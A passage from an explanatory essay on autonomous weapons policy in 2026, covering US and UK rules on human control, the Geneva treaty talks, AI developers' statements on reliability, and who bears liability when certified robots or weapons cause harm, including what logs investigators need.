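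On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the 2023 text does not cover specific testing protocols for AI, so an update could make the policy stricter on testing while loosening it elsewhere. A US Senate panel has also approved its own rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

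Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the doctrine, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it, and future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future. Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin working by 1 October 2027.

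*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the update should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, because software such as Maven doesn't fire anything, and a policy written around drones and missiles may not cover it even when it effectively chooses their targets.

A policy also needs people to carry it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the department's guidelines. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep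 monitoring the system after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, nobody will notice when an update or a new enemy tactic has made the original tests irrelevant.

### Britain's "appropriate" human involvement

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select targets. Many people take this to mean that a human chooses every target, and some officials have considered lifting that requirement. Semafor reports that one told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The defence ministry began reviewing its rules in February 2026. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, later said that a person might have to leave the decision to the machine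 in exceptional circumstances, though the government still denied planning to build weapons that kill without human control.

By December the government's public position had changed little. Luke Pollard, another defence minister, told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force and must be involved when a weapon detects, selects and attacks targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

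Whether an officer's involvement was "appropriate" to the context is harder for an inspector to check than whether he approved each target. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley within the next hour has chosen the type of target, the area and the time limit, and that may be enough if the valley has no civilians in it. It plainly isn't enough if he sends the drone to a town for a week. Britain could move from the first kind of mission towards the second without changing its wording.

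David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has changed his mind about autonomous weapons. In 2014 he chaired a university commission that doubted whether they could tell civilians from fighters. He now thinks AI could assess whether a target is legitimate and how many civilians might die, supervised by someone who doesn't approve each shot, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал*. His earlier doubt was about how reliably a machine distinguishes people in the field, and only tests there could remove it, even if he is right about how fast AI has improved.

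### The Geneva conference and binding limits

A treaty could set limits that no government could waive for itself. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, appealed for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

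Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November, after seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating new rules. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

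On 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years, after some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a campaigner calls it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The campaigner's description seems more accurate, because the states have committed to developing a text but not to following it.

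Supporters of binding limits argue that commanders cannot judge whether an attack is lawful if they cannot predict what the weapon will hit. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Supporters also cite the British official's remark about adversaries, arguing that if every army drops its safeguards because it expects the others to, they may all end up with weapons that none would have chosen. A treaty also gives some protection to people in the target area, who have no say in another country's review.

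Opponents of a ban answer that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Britain took this view for years, although it has now joined the consensus on preparing an international instrument. Opponents also argue that a strict rule would weaken those who obey it. Russian jamming can cut the link between a Ukrainian drone and its operator, which makes a drone that needs a person's approval useless. Air defences sometimes have only seconds to stop a missile. And if Arkin is right that robots could do better than frightened soldiers, a ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

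Perhaps the hardest objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is that compliance is difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting, which a unit can change in a minute. This makes cheating easy, but a treaty could still be useful. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without an inspection system. Investigators can also sometimes read a weapon's code from its wreckage, as Ukrainian officials say they did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

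A rule that a weapon must be "reliable enough" is difficult to enforce because an army cannot run the necessary tests against an enemy who keeps adapting. Testing whether a drone shuts down after an hour or stays inside a marked area is easier. A ban on targeting people would also remove the hardest recognition task, telling a fighter from a civilian, although people would still be inside or beside some of the targeted vehicles.

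States that want a treaty could also write one without the opponents, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty. Anews quotes the Red Cross as saying that 163 states supported a call in a UN committee in October to negotiate on autonomous weapons. A treaty among most of those states could influence what companies sell and what allies accept, but it would not bind the armies that most worry its supporters.

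### What AI developers say about reliability

In a public statement in February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models, said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He didn't rule out such weapons in the future, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

His company, Anthropic, was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its model Claude and Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

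OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. It said its models would not direct autonomous weapons and would run only on its own servers, accessed over the internet, whereas a weapon that works alone needs its software on board. But the contract wording OpenAI published bars the models from independently directing such weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon is rewriting that policy.

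These statements deserve some weight, because developers see more of their models' failures than anyone else. But neither company published a failure rate for a weapon's task, so nobody can compare their models with a soldier or with a tolerance level. Developers also care about their reputations, and refusing weapons work may please some customers and employees, though Anthropic's refusal put government business at risk, which makes it harder to dismiss as marketing. The statements also concern large general-purpose models, whereas many drones use much smaller programs that only recognise objects, and those programs need their own tests.

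Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he can imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must first be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

Trump's June memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and orders tests for reliability and security. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026) adds that contracts must prevent companies from disabling an AI system or materially changing it. A government has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its weapons during a war, but the clause also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault could not stop the system and would have to persuade the military to act.

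### Who pays when an approved robot does harm

A court can make somebody pay for the harm an autonomous machine causes, even though philosophers worry that nobody may deserve the blame. If a resident goes to hospital after taking a double dose from a fully certified dispenser, who is liable depends on what went wrong.

| What the records show | Who probably has to answer |
|---|---|
| The machine released a second pouch after a faulty update | The maker, and possibly the company that wrote the software |
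| The pharmacy packed two doses in one pouch | The pharmacy |
| The machine had reported a fault three times and staff kept using it | The care home |
| The doctor prescribed twice the right dose | The doctor or the doctor's employer |

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a resident injured by a robot has to show that it was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless. The maker stays liable for defects in updates that it controls. Having certificates doesn't exempt it from liability, but it isn't liable if the law required the feature that caused the harm. It may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries can remove this defence.

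A family can rarely prove a fault in software it cannot inspect, so a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a defect is still too technically difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the family has shown that it is likely.

Government approval can protect the maker of military equipment from liability. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled on the case of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. It held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This rule is a poor fit for software that learns, because nobody can specify precisely what the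 software will do. The duty to warn also gives contractors no reason to look for dangers they don't already know about.

Civilians in another country have even less chance of compensation. Under international law, a state is responsible for its forces' violations whichever machine they used and whether or not any individual is guilty, but a victim's family can rarely enforce this in court. To convict an officer of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove what he intended or knew, so a commander who believed a good test report may have done nothing criminal. But he cannot use the report as a defense if it covered tests in empty desert and he used the weapon in a town.

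To decide any of these cases, investigators need records that somebody planned before the accident.

| Question | Care robot | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What was running? | Software version, alarm threshold and who set it | Software version, target types and who loaded them |
| What did it sense? | Sensor readings from the minutes before | Camera pictures and navigation data |
| What did it decide? | The probability it calculated and the action it took | The label, its confidence and any alternatives |
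| What did people do? | Buttons they pressed and what each one did; who confirmed the alert and when | Who authorised the target, area and time; how long they checked; any attempt to stop the attack |
| How had it done before? | Hours in use, faults, and falls that staff found themselves | Launches, aborted attacks and known misidentifications |

The Pentagon's new software rules cover part of the first row by requiring teams to record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software.

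Logs also have to last long enough for an injured person to use them in a claim. The Machinery Regulation requires makers of autonomous machines to enable the machines to keep data on safety decisions for a year and a record of software versions for five years. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. But under the liability directive, an injured person has three years to bring a claim, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who made the product. A daughter who learns of a dispenser's fault two years after her mother's death may find that the company has lawfully deleted the record of that night. Keeping bathroom sensor data for years would invade residents' privacy, so a home could delete most of it quickly but keep the data from the hours around every fall, fault and unexplained injury.

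A drone usually destroys its own log when it explodes, and jamming may stop it from sending a copy. The army can at least record the drone's software, its target list, its permitted area and the name of the officer who gave the order. It should give this record to someone outside the unit before the drone takes off, because the unit would have a motive to get rid of it after a wrongful death.
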